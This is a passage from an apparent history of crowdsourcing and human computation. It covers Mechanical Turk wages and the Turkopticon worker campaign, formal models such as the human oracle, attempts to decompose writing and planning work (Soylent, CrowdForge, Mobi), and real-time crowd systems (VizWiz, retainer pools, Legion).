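Average earnings also depend on which workers are counted. Fast, experienced workers earned far more than beginners, who had to learn which tasks to avoid. Sherry Stanley, a worker in West Virginia, estimated that she lost two or three days to transcription tasks that looked well paid until she saw how long they took. Task design also affected pay. When Kittur and colleagues redesigned their task, they got better data, but the task took longer and still paid five cents, so a worker who took the median time went from earning $2 an hour to about 73 cents.

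Irani and Silberman point out that $2 an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and unacceptable to one in the United States, so no single figure would settle whether the pay was fair. Many American workers earned less than the US minimum wage. This was possible because Amazon classified workers as independent contractors, to whom the minimum wage did not apply. Irani and Silberman doubted that this classification would survive a legal challenge. In a 1985 case, American courts had ruled that people paid a fixed amount for each telephone number they looked up at home were employees entitled to the minimum wage.

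### Hidden labour and Turkopticon

Irani and Silberman argued that Mechanical Turk depended on keeping workers out of sight. Requesters who reached people only through code and web forms could see themselves as building clever technology and give little thought to being employers. Comparing workers to software therefore made low pay and unexplained rejections easier to overlook. In 2014, workers made a similar complaint in letters to Bezos, asking him to recognise them as "actual human beings".

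In an early survey, Irani and Silberman asked workers what they would put in a "bill of rights". Of the 67 who replied, 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, 26 wanted faster payment and only seven mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. The survey can't establish how common these problems were, because the sample was small and the question was deliberately provocative. But the replies suggest that workers objected at least as much to having no recourse as to low pay.

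In 2009, Irani and Silberman responded by launching Turkopticon, a browser extension that showed workers' reviews of each requester next to that requester's tasks. Workers rated requesters on how well they communicated, how generously and promptly they paid, and how fairly they judged the work. According to the ACM Queue article, Amazon already kept statistics on requesters but did not publish them. At its peak, about 20,000 workers used Turkopticon each month.

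The main argument for the platform was that it offered work to people who had few other options. Stanley had no transport and lived in an area where the coal mines were closing. She could find tasks at any hour and do them from home, without a manager. Later, she found a group of workers online who shared well-paid tasks and became something like office colleagues. But she also said she did the work because she had no other choice, so her story supports both sides. Workers disagreed about what should change. Several survey respondents wanted a union, and several others opposed one.

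Turkopticon's founders came to have mixed feelings about its success. They had hoped it would embarrass Amazon into building its own system for rating requesters. Instead, as Turkopticon recounted in 2013, Amazon executives said "the community handles the problems". In *Turkopticon*, a later history of the project, Irani (2025) wrote that Amazon had in effect handed the work of looking after its workers to volunteers.

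The workers began running Turkopticon themselves in 2019. They campaigned against mass rejections, in which a requester refuses to pay for a whole batch of work. In 2022, the company AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. The lost wages were only about $700, but the rejections also lowered workers' approval rates and could shut them out of better-paid work. According to Irani, Amazon admitted six months later that the rejections were wrong, but refused to compensate the workers. A petition with a few thousand signatures asked Amazon to limit how much a mass rejection could damage a worker's rating, but three years of campaigning produced no concrete change.

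Turkopticon widened its work in 2024 to cover people who produce data on any platform. Its organisers worked with the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity on a 2025 report about American data workers. Turkopticon said in its review of 2025 that it would continue organising in 2026.

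## Formal models and taxonomies, 2005 to 2014

In his 2005 thesis, von Ahn treated people as processors in a large distributed computer, each doing a small part of the work, and compared designing a human computation game to designing an algorithm. Computer scientists expect the inventor of a sorting algorithm to prove that it always returns a sorted list and to show how its running time grows with the list's length. Von Ahn wanted designers of human computation to meet similar standards of correctness and efficiency.

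In 2011, Law and von Ahn compared human computation with Donald Knuth's definition of an algorithm. For Knuth, an algorithm has inputs and outputs, stops after a finite number of steps, and consists of unambiguous steps that a person could carry out exactly with pencil and paper. Human computation often doesn't meet the requirement that steps be unambiguous. For example, a requester can easily ask someone to look for suspicious activity in security footage, but would struggle to write down every step for finding it.

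Correctness is also harder to define, since two people may answer the same question differently. Law and von Ahn suggested judging a procedure by how well it produces the right answer when some of its steps go wrong, but left open whether anyone could define this formally. Efficiency is easier to define. A designer can count the operations and the questions put to people, and measure the time taken (including the time workers take to find the task) and the money spent.

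### A machine that can ask a person

In 2011, Law and von Ahn knew of only one serious attempt to formalise this kind of accounting, Shahaf and Amir's *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007). The paper extends the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by letting it consult a human oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle answers certain questions on request, and the theory doesn't model how it finds the answers.

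The work needed to solve a problem is then a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the human's work and Φ_M is the machine's, both as functions of the input size *n*. For reading printed text, Shahaf and Amir give the pair as ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩. The human's work does not grow with the length of the text, and the machine's grows no faster than some fixed power of it. Constant human work makes sense if print uses a limited set of letter shapes, because a person could name each shape once and a program could match the rest. It would not hold for the smudged words in reCAPTCHA, since every smudge is different.

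The model can also show how much more people have to read when they don't remember earlier exchanges. Suppose a machine gets a person's help to hold a conversation of *n* sentences. If the same person helps throughout and remembers the conversation, the machine passes on one new sentence each time. If a different person helps each time, the machine has to send the whole conversation so far, which makes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 sentences in total. For a conversation of 100 sentences, people have to read 5,050 sentences instead of 100.

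Shahaf and Amir wanted to classify problems in artificial intelligence and make progress on them easier to measure. According to *Eyal Amir*, a University of Illinois profile of his research, AI researchers had tried to split such problems into elements and solve each in isolation. Amir thought this missed the underlying computational issue.

R. Jordan Crouser, a computer scientist at Tufts University, wrote in his thesis, *Toward Theoretical Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation* (2013), that researchers chose problems largely by intuition and by following trends in the field. They could therefore put a lot of resources into combining people and machines for a problem that one or the other could solve better alone. In *Toward Complexity Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation* (2014), Crouser, Hescott and Chang proposed the Human Oracle Model to measure how much human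 processing an algorithm uses. They used the model to compare several well-known systems and made a preliminary map of the problems that such systems can solve.

### Finding the best photograph

Suppose a program has to find the best of *n* photographs by showing a person only two at a time and asking which is better. The fewest questions it can ask is *n* − 1, because each answer eliminates one photograph and every photograph except the best has to be eliminated. The machine only has to keep track of which photographs remain, so the complexity pair is ⟨*n* − 1, O(*n*)⟩.

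The program could choose a favourite from 16 photographs by comparing the current favourite with each new photograph in turn, or by running a knockout tournament with rounds of eight, four, two and one comparisons. Both methods take 15 questions, but workers can answer all the questions in a tournament round at once. If each posting takes five minutes to come back, the tournament takes 20 minutes and the one-by-one method takes 75.

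The choice matters even more when people make mistakes. If each answer has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the best photograph wins the tournament with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, because it has to win four comparisons. In the one-by-one method, it has to win between one and 15 comparisons, depending on when it appears. If the order is random, it wins only about 46 per cent of the time, although both methods use 15 questions.

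The program can improve its reliability by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. In the tournament, three answers per comparison raise the chance of success to 0.972⁴, or about 89 per cent, and require 45 answers in total. Five raise it to about 97 per cent and require 75. With *n* photographs, *k* answers per comparison require *k*(*n* − 1) answers in total. The *k* needed for a given reliability grows very slowly with *n*, because doubling the number of photographs adds only one round.

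Law and von Ahn give the reasoning behind the majority vote. If every worker has the same error rate ε, and *v* out of *k* workers choose an answer, the likelihood of those votes if that answer is right is proportional to

(1 − ε)^*v* × ε^(*k* − *v*).

With ε = 0.1 and no prior reason to favour either photograph, a vote of two to one gives odds of 9 to 1 that the majority is right, and a unanimous vote of three gives odds of 729 to 1. A program can save money by asking a third person only if the first two disagree, which happens 18 per cent of the time. This gives the same result as always asking three people, but reduces the average number of answers the tournament needs from 45 to about 33.

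This assumes there is a best photograph. Law and von Ahn distinguish objective truths, such as whether a patient has cancer, from cultural ones, such as whether a face is attractive, where the answer depends on whom the requester asks. People might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The program would still return a winner after *n* − 1 questions, but comparing the photographs in another order could have produced a different winner.

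### Two ways of sorting the systems

Other researchers tried to organise the field by classifying its systems. Quinn and Bederson used six dimensions, most of them illustrated by systems described earlier:

- Motivation is why people take part: for pay, enjoyment, reputation or altruism, or because the work is part of something they are already doing, as with reCAPTCHA. Their example of altruism is the search for Jim Gray, a computer scientist who went missing while sailing in 2007. More than 12,000 volunteers looked through over 560,000 satellite images but didn't find him.
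- Quality control is how the system guards against mistakes and cheating. It may require matching answers, mix in questions with known answers, have other workers review the results, or check answers automatically, as Foldit does.
- Aggregation is how the system combines contributions. It may collect separate facts, take an average, or have each worker improve the last one's answer. In a search like the one for Gray, only the contribution that finds the target has any value.
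- Human skill is the particular ability that the system needs from people. Quinn and Bederson advise designers to define it narrowly. People could look through every image each time somebody searches, but it is far cheaper to have them label the images once and let a computer search the labels.
- Process order is the order in which the requester, the worker and the computer act.
- Task-request cardinality is how many people work on how many requests.

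They hoped that unused combinations would suggest new systems. For instance, they knew of no system in which one person handled each request out of altruism, and imagined such a service for answering blind people's questions. If the volunteers were trustworthy, the service would not need several people to answer the same question.

Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009), in *Harnessing Crowds*, started from the broader idea of collective intelligence, which they defined as groups of individuals doing things together that seem intelligent. They collected 249 examples from the web, partly by paying Mechanical Turk workers as little as three cents per suggestion. For each task in a system, they asked what people are doing, who does it, why and how.

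Malone and colleagues classify collective work by what is done, who does it, why and how. People either create something or decide something. The work is done by whoever in a crowd chooses to do it, or by someone a person in authority picks, which they call hierarchy. The motives are money, love (which includes enjoyment) and glory. How a crowd works depends on whether its members contribute independently. Independent creations form a collection (a contest is one kind), while dependent ones form a collaboration. Decisions can bind the whole group, through voting, consensus, averaging or a prediction market, or each person can decide separately.

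The table applies both schemes to the ESP game, to a HIT that asks five workers whether a picture shows a dog, and to Wikipedia. Malone and colleagues did not classify the ESP game or HITs, so those entries are inferred from their definitions.

| Scheme and dimension | ESP game | Dog HIT | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn and Bederson: motivation | Enjoyment | Pay | Excluded |
| Quality control | Output agreement | Redundancy, reputation | Excluded |
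| Aggregation | Collection | Majority vote | Excluded |
| Human skill | Visual recognition | Visual recognition | Excluded |
| Process order | Worker, requester, computer | Requester, worker | Excluded |
| Cardinality | Many-to-many | Few-to-one | Excluded |
| Malone and colleagues: what | Create labels, decide which count | Decide on the answer, decide whom to pay | Create and edit articles, decide which to keep |
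| Who | Crowd | Crowd for the answer, requester for the payment | Crowd, with an administrator for final deletions |
| Why | Love, perhaps glory | Money | Love and glory |
| How | Collection, consensus | Voting, hierarchy | Collection, collaboration, consensus, voting, hierarchy |

The clearest disagreement is over Wikipedia. Malone and colleagues treat it as a central example, but Quinn and Bederson exclude it from human computation because its writers choose their own tasks. Under Malone and colleagues' broader scheme, Wikipedia looks rather like the ESP game, since both depend on unpaid volunteers from an open crowd. The scheme's four questions do not show the difference in control between the two. A Wikipedia editor can decide that an article needs a new section, while an ESP player can only respond to the picture on the screen.

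Quinn and Bederson also classify whole systems, while Malone and colleagues classify each task separately. Classifying tasks separately suits Wikipedia better, because its editors settle the wording of an article by consensus but vote on whether to delete it. It also shows that different people make the decisions in the HIT: five workers decide whether the picture shows a dog, but the requester alone decides whether they get paid. The six dimensions make this difference easy to miss.

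### How people differ from processors

The photograph example gave every worker the same error rate, but real workers differ in skill. One of the oldest methods for handling this came from medicine. Dawid and Skene wanted to combine several doctors' assessments of patients whose true condition was unknown. Their method, as Law and von Ahn describe it, gives each doctor a table of error rates showing how often the doctor reports one condition when the patient has another. A program estimates each patient's condition from the assessments, uses those estimates to work out how reliable each doctor is, and then estimates the conditions again, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

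Errors that people share are harder to correct. In the Yahoo hotel experiment, asking five people each question barely improved accuracy. Law and von Ahn warn that majority voting works badly when most workers are novices who make the same mistakes. They also describe later models that estimate each question's difficulty as well as each worker's skill. These models can account for a blurred photograph of a bird that confuses everyone. But if nearly everyone misidentifies a clear photograph in the same way, the votes look the same as if the question were easy and the answer correct.

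Waterhouse, a researcher at Google, proposed valuing people's answers by how much they reduce uncertainty about the right one. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, a worker who is right nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits of information on average, while one who is right six times in ten provides only 0.03. A worker who is always wrong provides a full bit, since the program can reverse the answer. This is a better measure than the number of questions asked, because a second worker who always makes the same mistakes as the first adds no information, even though their answers cost as much.

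A person's error rate also changes over time as they learn or tire. TurKontrol, a program that Law and von Ahn describe, can adjust the workflow as the work proceeds. It estimates how likely an average worker is to improve the current answer and uses this to choose the next step. A designer could also track how each worker's accuracy changes, but that requires many answers from the same person, and Mechanical Turk appealed to requesters because they didn't need to know who did the work.

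Motives are probably the most serious problem for the processor model. People, unlike processors, work differently depending on the pay, the rules and the wording of the task. Kittur and colleagues got rid of most useless answers by redesigning their rating task, so the error rate was not a fixed property of the workers. Game theory can model incentives, as it did for the ESP game, but that analysis had to assume what players wanted. Malone and colleagues suspected that getting people's motives wrong was the biggest single cause of failed projects, although they knew of no systematic study.

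### What the theory could predict

The formal work gave researchers a shared vocabulary and a way to compare costs. A designer who knows which questions people can answer, and how reliably, can use the theory to show that a knockout tournament is better than comparing photographs one by one. These results are useful, but they come after the hardest part of the design, finding questions that people can answer separately and whose answers combine into a solution.

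The human-oracle model doesn't help with that part, because it takes the list of answerable questions as given. If the list includes "write a good essay on this subject", the essay takes only one question. If it includes only questions about single sentences, the designer can't use the model to find out whether any number of them would produce a good essay. Malone and colleagues recommend a collection when people can do small pieces of the work independently, and a collaboration when they can't but there is a satisfactory way to manage the dependencies between pieces. This advice is sensible, but it also assumes that the manager already knows whether the work can be divided.

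Some later research examined what makes a task hard for people. *The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017) applied the methods of theoretical computer science to what people can work out in their heads, such as passwords that an eavesdropper with a powerful computer could not predict. In *Modeling Task Complexity in Crowdsourcing* (2016), workers rated the complexity of 61 real tasks, and a statistical model could predict their ratings from how each task looked and how its description was worded. In five years of data from Mechanical Turk, the same features also improved predictions of how well tasks would go. This comes closer to a useful forecast, but it covers only tasks that somebody has already designed and does not predict whether a larger job can be split into such tasks.

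Some problems did divide well. Law and von Ahn describe an experiment in which people had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Each person controlled one point and could see only its neighbours, yet the groups found optimal solutions within the time allowed on many kinds of network. This worked partly because a colouring is valid if every point differs from its neighbours, so each person could see any conflict that involved their own point. An essay, by contrast, can contradict itself even if every sentence is good, and someone who sees only one sentence can't notice. Law and von Ahn called deciding how far to divide an operation "more an art than a science", and designers mostly did it by splitting up a task, paying people to try it and reading the results.

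## The hope that complex work could be decomposed, 2009 to 2012

Between 2009 and 2012, several research groups tried to show that crowds could do much more than label pictures. They hypothesized that strangers working for a few minutes each could together write, edit, plan and analyse if software divided the work well. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Crowd-Powered Systems*, Bernstein (2012) proposed breaking complex tasks into "simpler, verifiable steps". Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues aimed more broadly at general problem solving, and wanted methods for splitting a problem, sending each part to people who could solve it, and recombining the solutions.

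Breaking complex work into small pieces was an ambitious hope for a marketplace of simple tasks that paid a few cents each. But Aniket Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University foresaw that requesters could one day call on hundreds of thousands or even millions of workers for creative work.

The idea came partly from the assembly line, which divides labour much as de Prony did, and partly from distributed computing, where many computers share one job. Google's MapReduce was a popular way to organise such jobs. To count how often each word appears on a million web pages, every computer counts the words on its own pages (the "map" step), and then the program adds up the counts for each word (the "reduce" step). The programmer only has to write these two steps, because MapReduce assigns the work to the machines and deals with any that fail.

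Both models make the last stage, combining the parts, look easier than it is for most writing or planning. Word counts can be added in any order without losing anything, and an assembly line starts from a finished design whose parts already fit together. An essay writer rarely has such a design and usually works out much of it while writing.

### Four systems

Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) wanted to show in *TurKit* that a programmer could call on people as easily as on any other function. The programmer wrote a short script, and TurKit posted the tasks and brought back the answers. It also saved every answer, so a programmer could correct a faulty script and run it again without paying for the same work twice. In one test, workers took turns deciphering a badly blurred passage about television. The fourth version had "festival" in three places where it didn't belong, but the twelfth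 had only one wrong word. Over a year, 20 scripts collected 29,731 answers for $364.85, or just over a cent each. The programmer still had to divide the work, deciding what to ask, in what order, and when to stop.

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built Soylent to show that crowd workers could edit a document reliably. A writer selected text in Microsoft Word and got back a shorter version or a set of corrections. Some workers marked the places that needed attention, others rewrote them, and a third group voted on the rewrites. Bernstein and colleagues had arrived at these three steps through dozens of experiments. Soylent cut five test documents to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length, for an average of $1.41 a paragraph. In a separate proofreading test, it caught 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of them, while Word's own checker found 15. The writer still had to choose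 the text, review the edits and decide whether to remove a whole argument.

CrowdForge, which Kittur and colleagues presented in 2011, applied MapReduce to writing. One worker wrote an outline. For each heading, several others each looked up a fact, and another turned those facts into a paragraph. The software then placed the paragraphs one after another. The five resulting articles about New York City averaged 658 words and cost $3.26 each. Other workers rated them 4.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for eight articles by single workers who were each paid $3.05, and 3.95 for the Simple English Wikipedia entry. Workers chose the headings, but the designers had fixed the steps. A harder test was to turn a scientific paper into a news story. The designers needed two professional journalists to help plan the structure, and the work took 31 subtasks and cost about $100.

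The New York result was surprisingly good, but it comes from only 13 articles, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The people who wrote articles alone averaged only 393 words, so they may have put in less effort. The ratings also reflect readers' impressions and don't establish whether the facts were correct.

Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic*, tried to have the crowd plan the work as well. The requester typed a request in ordinary language, and workers could carry it out or split it into smaller requests, which other workers could split again. Turkomatic was the closest of the four to a test of the general hypothesis, because its designers supplied only a procedure for dividing work, not a plan for each kind of job. Crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful. Quality improved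 substantially when the requester, who knew what the job was for, watched the plan take shape, changed tasks and asked for new answers where necessary.

Dai, Mausam and Weld hoped to show with TurKontrol that software could take over some of this supervision. But a program can more easily decide whether another round of improvement is worth the money than decide what the rounds should be.

### How errors build up along a chain

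Even if a job can be split, mistakes build up. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of success, and all must succeed, the job's chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Redundancy seems to solve most of this problem. With a majority vote of three workers, each step succeeds 99.275 per cent of the time, which raises the job's chance of success to 0.99275²⁰, or about 86 per cent. The job then needs 60 answers instead of 20, or about 42 on average if the program asks a third worker only when the first two disagree.

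The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Each worker's accuracy | 20 steps, one worker each | 20 steps, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, independent errors | 36% | 86% |
| 95%, but one step in 50 misleads everyone | 36% | 63% |
| 90%, independent errors | 12% | 57% |
| 70%, independent errors | 0.08% | 0.8% |

An accuracy of 95 per cent is generous for open-ended work. Bernstein and colleagues found that roughly 30 per cent of results from such tasks were poor, which matches the last row. At that rate, even three workers per step would almost never get through 20 dependent steps without a mistake.

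Shared errors also greatly reduce the chance of success. In the second row, workers are right 95 per cent of the time on average, but some of the mistakes come from steps that everybody gets wrong. Adding voters can't fix those steps, so the chance of success can never rise above 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The Yahoo hotel experiment had this problem. A chain of workers can also create shared errors. Little and colleagues noticed that bad guesses early in a blurred passage could mislead later workers.

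Open-ended work often has no majority answer, and the people who judge the different answers make mistakes too. In Soylent, 37 of the 126 suggested ways to shorten the text were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of these, but also 15 grammatical ones. That left 92 suggestions, 18 of them ungrammatical, so voting reduced the share of ungrammatical suggestions only from 29 to 20 per cent.

These figures may slightly understate how well the voters did. The voters also had to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, so some of the 15 may have been rightly rejected. The instructions required every voter to mark at least one rewrite as badly written and one as changing the meaning, even if all of them were fine. But three to five people voted on each rewrite in Soylent. If each had judged the grammar correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others, the majority would have been right at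 least 97 per cent of the time, rather than about 74 per cent.

CrowdForge dealt with different answers in another way, by combining them. Twenty workers each received three outlines for an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and made a new one from their parts. When other workers compared an original outline with a combined one, they chose the combined one 61 per cent of the time. Combining outlines also got rid of the worst ones. However, the method required a worker to look at all three versions at once, which is easy with outlines but much harder with long reports.

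The calculation also assumes that 20 steps done well produce a good result. One of Soylent's test sentences described two groups of bits in a computer key and gave each group's name in brackets. One worker shortened the first half by cutting the name, and another shortened the second half by cutting the description. Either cut would have been fine if both workers had made it, but because they were working on different parts, neither could have known that their cuts would leave the two halves mismatched.

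The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, though, because it assumes that every mistake ruins the result. Later workers sometimes corrected earlier mistakes, as they did when they removed "festival" from the blurred passage. A designer can therefore get better results than the table suggests by letting workers see and change earlier work. But the workers then have more to read, and may copy mistakes they would not have made on their own.

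### Which work divided well

The best results came from jobs whose parts hardly depended on each other. In an encyclopedia article about a city, for example, one person can usually write the paragraph on history and another the paragraph on transport without seeing each other's work. CrowdForge also produced a table comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed what mattered when choosing a car, another listed possible models, and others filled in the cells, which they could do separately because facts about the safety of a Honda Odyssey don't depend on facts about a Ford Escape. The table took 54 HITs and cost $3.70, while the researchers could not get any worker to make a similar one alone, even for more money. This is good evidence that splitting a job can make people willing to do it, but it doesn't show that one person couldn't have done it.

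It also helped if someone could check a piece quickly without studying the rest. In Soylent's proofreading test, 28 of the 62 corrections workers suggested were ungrammatical, yet the corrections that won the vote fixed most of the errors. A reader can usually tell in a few seconds whether a sentence is grammatical. Checks were less useful when they required knowledge that the workers lacked. In one passage, workers did not know that GUI means "graphical user interface", so they could not tell that the author had meant the plural.

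This kind of checking was possible because the goal stayed the same. The designer could write an instruction such as "Make this paragraph shorter without changing its meaning" once and give it to every worker at every step. The same was true of filling in a table or reading a blurred passage.

Work that had to be consistent as a whole was much harder to divide. Zhang, Law and colleagues (2012), in *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints*, argued that the usual approach of dividing a job into separate tasks does not suit essays and travel plans. An essay needs a consistent tone and a coherent argument throughout. In a plan for a day trip, an extra hour at a museum leaves an hour less for everything else. The New York articles don't really contradict this, since an encyclopedia entry needs much less coherence than an argument.

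Their alternative was Mobi, a trip planner in which every worker could see and edit the whole plan. The requester could ask, for example, for at least two hours of "cool artsy things". Workers marked which activities belonged in that category, and the software added up the hours without interpreting the phrase. If the plan broke a requirement, a list showed the next worker what needed attention. Mobi's plans for eight American cities all met their numerical requirements. The New York plan took 17 workers and cost $9.60. When workers planned without the list, the plans for some of the cities still broke a requirement at the end of the trial. The work could be divided into small contributions, but it helped to let every worker see the whole plan and to have software check the totals.

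CrowdForge's designers faced a related problem with their news story. A worker who read only part of the scientific paper might miss its point, but reading all of it was too much for a small task. The designers therefore gave workers the abstract, or the section on a single experiment, along with an example of what they wanted. Four expert judges gave the opening paragraphs average scores of between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7, and the descriptions of the research between 1.8 and 4.4. None of these pieces mentioned one of the paper's important findings, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular, although the paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed it too. The judges scored the pieces separately, so the test gives little idea of how coherent a complete article would have been.

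The evidence about changing goals is less direct, because most of the test jobs had fixed goals. The plans did change, but usually because the designers changed them. For the news story, the designers first asked workers to read the article and name its most important finding, saw that this was too much, and tried several other versions. People who understood the whole job had therefore done much of the adjusting before the final workflow ran. Later studies looked more closely at what happens when workers have to adjust the plan themselves.

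Mobi's designers cited an earlier experiment in which people planning a day of errands kept switching between details and the overall plan, because working on one often changed their view of the other. CrowdForge's workflow did not allow this switching. A worker who realized, while looking up facts for a heading, that the heading was wrong could not change the outline.

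## Crowds inside interactive software: VizWiz, Legion and Chorus, 2010 to 2026

Writers could do something else while Soylent shortened a paragraph, but some programs are useful only if the answer comes while the user waits. A blind person holding two cans, for example, needs to know right away which one is the corn. Early crowd tasks usually went out in batches that took hours or days, and even Soylent took at least 22 minutes. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen put the limit for interactive software at about ten seconds, after which people lose focus on what they were doing.

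Researchers who wanted to put crowds inside such software had to get workers within seconds, and then make several strangers act like one helper.

### Getting the wait down to seconds

*VizWiz*, a 2010 paper by Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, introduced an iPhone app of the same name for blind people. The user took a photo, spoke a question about it and heard answers from workers on Mechanical Turk. A program called quikTurkit started recruiting these workers as soon as the user began taking the picture. Users took 78 seconds on average to take the photo, record the question and send both, so quikTurkit had more than a minute to recruit workers before the question arrived.

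quikTurkit posted up to 64 times as many HITs as it needed, because only a fraction would find a worker in the first few minutes. Each HIT asked for answers to three questions, and workers answered old ones until a new one came in. Whenever a worker finished an answer, the site next showed them the question with the fewest answers so far, which put new questions at the front.

In a week-long trial of VizWiz, 11 blind people asked 82 questions and waited an average of 133 seconds for the first answer. Each question received an average of 3.3 answers and cost about seven cents. Three of the participants then tried a version that aimed to keep eight workers busy all day, and they got a correct answer in 27 seconds on average. The worker pool cost $4.67 an hour regardless of how many questions came in. The three users asked 15 questions in 24 hours, so each question cost about $7.50. Bigham and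 colleagues pointed out that the same pool could produce 700 answers an hour, so many users could share the cost.

*Crowds in Two Seconds* (Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues, 2011) replaced the wasteful practice of paying people to repeat old work with a retainer, a small payment for staying available to start within seconds. Workers accepted the task in advance, left its browser tab open and did other work. When a request arrived, a dialog box and a chime called them back. They earned roughly half a cent to a cent for each minute on retainer.

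To test this, Bernstein and colleagues asked workers to click on the verbs in a paragraph. When the longest possible wait was under ten minutes, about half of the workers responded to the alert within two seconds. When it was 30 minutes, the median response took 10.3 seconds, and only half of the workers finished the task. With waits of up to ten minutes, a three-cent bonus for responding within two seconds raised the share who did so from 25 to 61 per cent.

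Bernstein and colleagues would put eight workers on retainer to get five within three seconds. In their test with the bonus, 74 per cent of workers responded that quickly. If workers respond independently, at least five of the eight will respond within three seconds about 87 per cent of the time.

Workers still took a second or two to notice the alert and return. In *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012), Bernstein, Karger and Miller proposed calling them back before the request arrived. In their experiment, workers answered the alert, watched a loading screen for up to 20 seconds, and then had to click on a picture of a mole as soon as it appeared. The median worker moved the mouse towards it after 0.50 seconds, and the length of the wait made almost no difference. Without the early alert, the median was 1.36 seconds.

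The experiment used a game, and people may react more slowly to duller work. The method also requires software to predict roughly when the next request will come. A busy service can estimate this from its average traffic, and an app can treat a user opening the camera as a sign that a request is coming, as VizWiz did.

The VizWiz times below include answering the question, while the other two cover only getting a worker to start.

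| Method | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VizWiz, recruiting while the user takes the photo | Average time to first answer | 133 seconds |
| VizWiz, with a standing pool of workers | Average time to correct answer | 27 seconds |
| Ten-minute retainer with a bonus | Median response to the alert | 1.7 seconds |
| Calling workers back before the request | Median time to first mouse movement | 0.5 seconds |

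### How many workers to keep waiting

A retainer works only if somebody is still waiting when a request arrives. The 2012 paper used Erlang's loss formula to calculate how often the pool would be empty. The same formula gives the chance that a caller finds all of a telephone system's lines busy.

Suppose that requests arrive at an average rate λ, and that each takes one worker out of the pool. The system immediately starts looking for a replacement, which takes an average time of 1/μ. The load, ρ = λ/μ, is then the average number of requests that arrive in the time it takes to replace one worker. If a full pool has *c* workers, the chance that a request finds nobody waiting is

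π(*c*) = (ρ^*c* / *c*!) ÷ (sum of ρ^*k* / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *c*).

If one request arrives each minute and a replacement takes a minute to find, ρ is 1. With three workers, the chance of an empty pool is (1/6) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 6.3 per cent. With four, it falls to 1.5 per cent.

The requester pays only for the workers who are waiting, on average *c* − ρ(1 − π(*c*)) of them. At half a cent a minute each, a pool of three costs about 62 cents an hour and a pool of four about 90 cents. Adding the fourth worker costs less than 30 cents an hour and reduces failures from one request in 16 to one in 65.

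Sharing a pool helps even more. If two requesters each have a load of 1 and a pool of three workers, each finds its pool empty 6.3 per cent of the time. A combined pool of six workers with a load of 2 is empty only 1.2 per cent of the time. Bernstein and colleagues therefore suggested that crowdsourcing platforms run one retainer pool for all their requesters.

The model assumes steady average rates, an unlimited supply of replacements, and requests that arrive independently of one another. Bernstein and colleagues wrote that the formula holds whatever the distribution of arrival and recruitment times, but this is true only of recruitment times. If requests come in bursts, the pool will be empty more often than the formula predicts. The researchers did acknowledge that jobs on Mechanical Turk arrive unevenly, and suggested that designers could solve the problem numerically using observed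 arrival times.

More seriously, 10 to 20 per cent of workers on retainer never responded to the alert. The paper's simplest correction adds this share to the chance of an empty pool. If 15 per cent don't respond, a pool of four fails about 16.5 per cent of the time, and adding a fifth worker barely changes that. Bernstein and colleagues also proposed alerting a second worker when the first doesn't respond quickly, which would help more.

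### Making a crowd act like one person

Most of these systems showed every worker the whole problem, whereas CrowdForge had given each worker a part. They still needed a way to get one answer or action from several workers.

VizWiz left this to the user, who heard each worker's answer. The first answer was correct for 71 of the 82 questions, and at least one of the first three was always correct. But Bigham and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it accurately explained why the photo didn't help, and only 55 of the questions could be answered from their photos. Many of the other photos were too dark or blurred, which the users could not see. One user asked what temperature the oven was set to. The first worker guessed 425 degrees but said the picture was hard to make out. The next two answered 400 and 450, so the user had a useful warning but still didn't know the temperature.

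Adrenaline, a camera app that Bernstein and colleagues built to demonstrate the retainer, looked for agreement among workers while they were still working. It recorded a ten-second video, and several workers each moved a slider to find the best frame. Once a third of them had stayed within the same quarter of the video for two seconds, the program limited everyone to that quarter and repeated the process. It chose a photo in a median of 11.6 seconds, two seconds faster than waiting for the first worker to finish alone. Having workers choose frames separately and others vote on them took 41.9 seconds, but the people who had taken the videos rated those photos 6.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.8 for Adrenaline's. The ratings varied widely, so the difference in quality is less certain than the difference in speed.

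Legion let a crowd control an existing program, or even a robot. Workers all watched the same live video of the screen and sent mouse and keyboard input at the same time. *Using Real-time Feedback to Improve* describes how software then combined this input into a single stream. Averaging would not work, because if half the workers steered a robot left around a chair and half steered it right, the robot would drive straight into the chair. Legion's designers compared five methods, including passing on everybody's input and taking a vote every few moments. Another method elected as leader the worker whose recent input best matched everyone else's, and passed on only that person's input. The leader could carry out a plan without interference, but lost control if another worker's input came to match the group's more closely.

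Legion typically responded to events in under a second, according to *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017). A related system, View, had several workers answer a blind person's questions about live video. Together they answered faster, more accurately and more completely than individual workers did, but View never went into public use, partly because of the cost.

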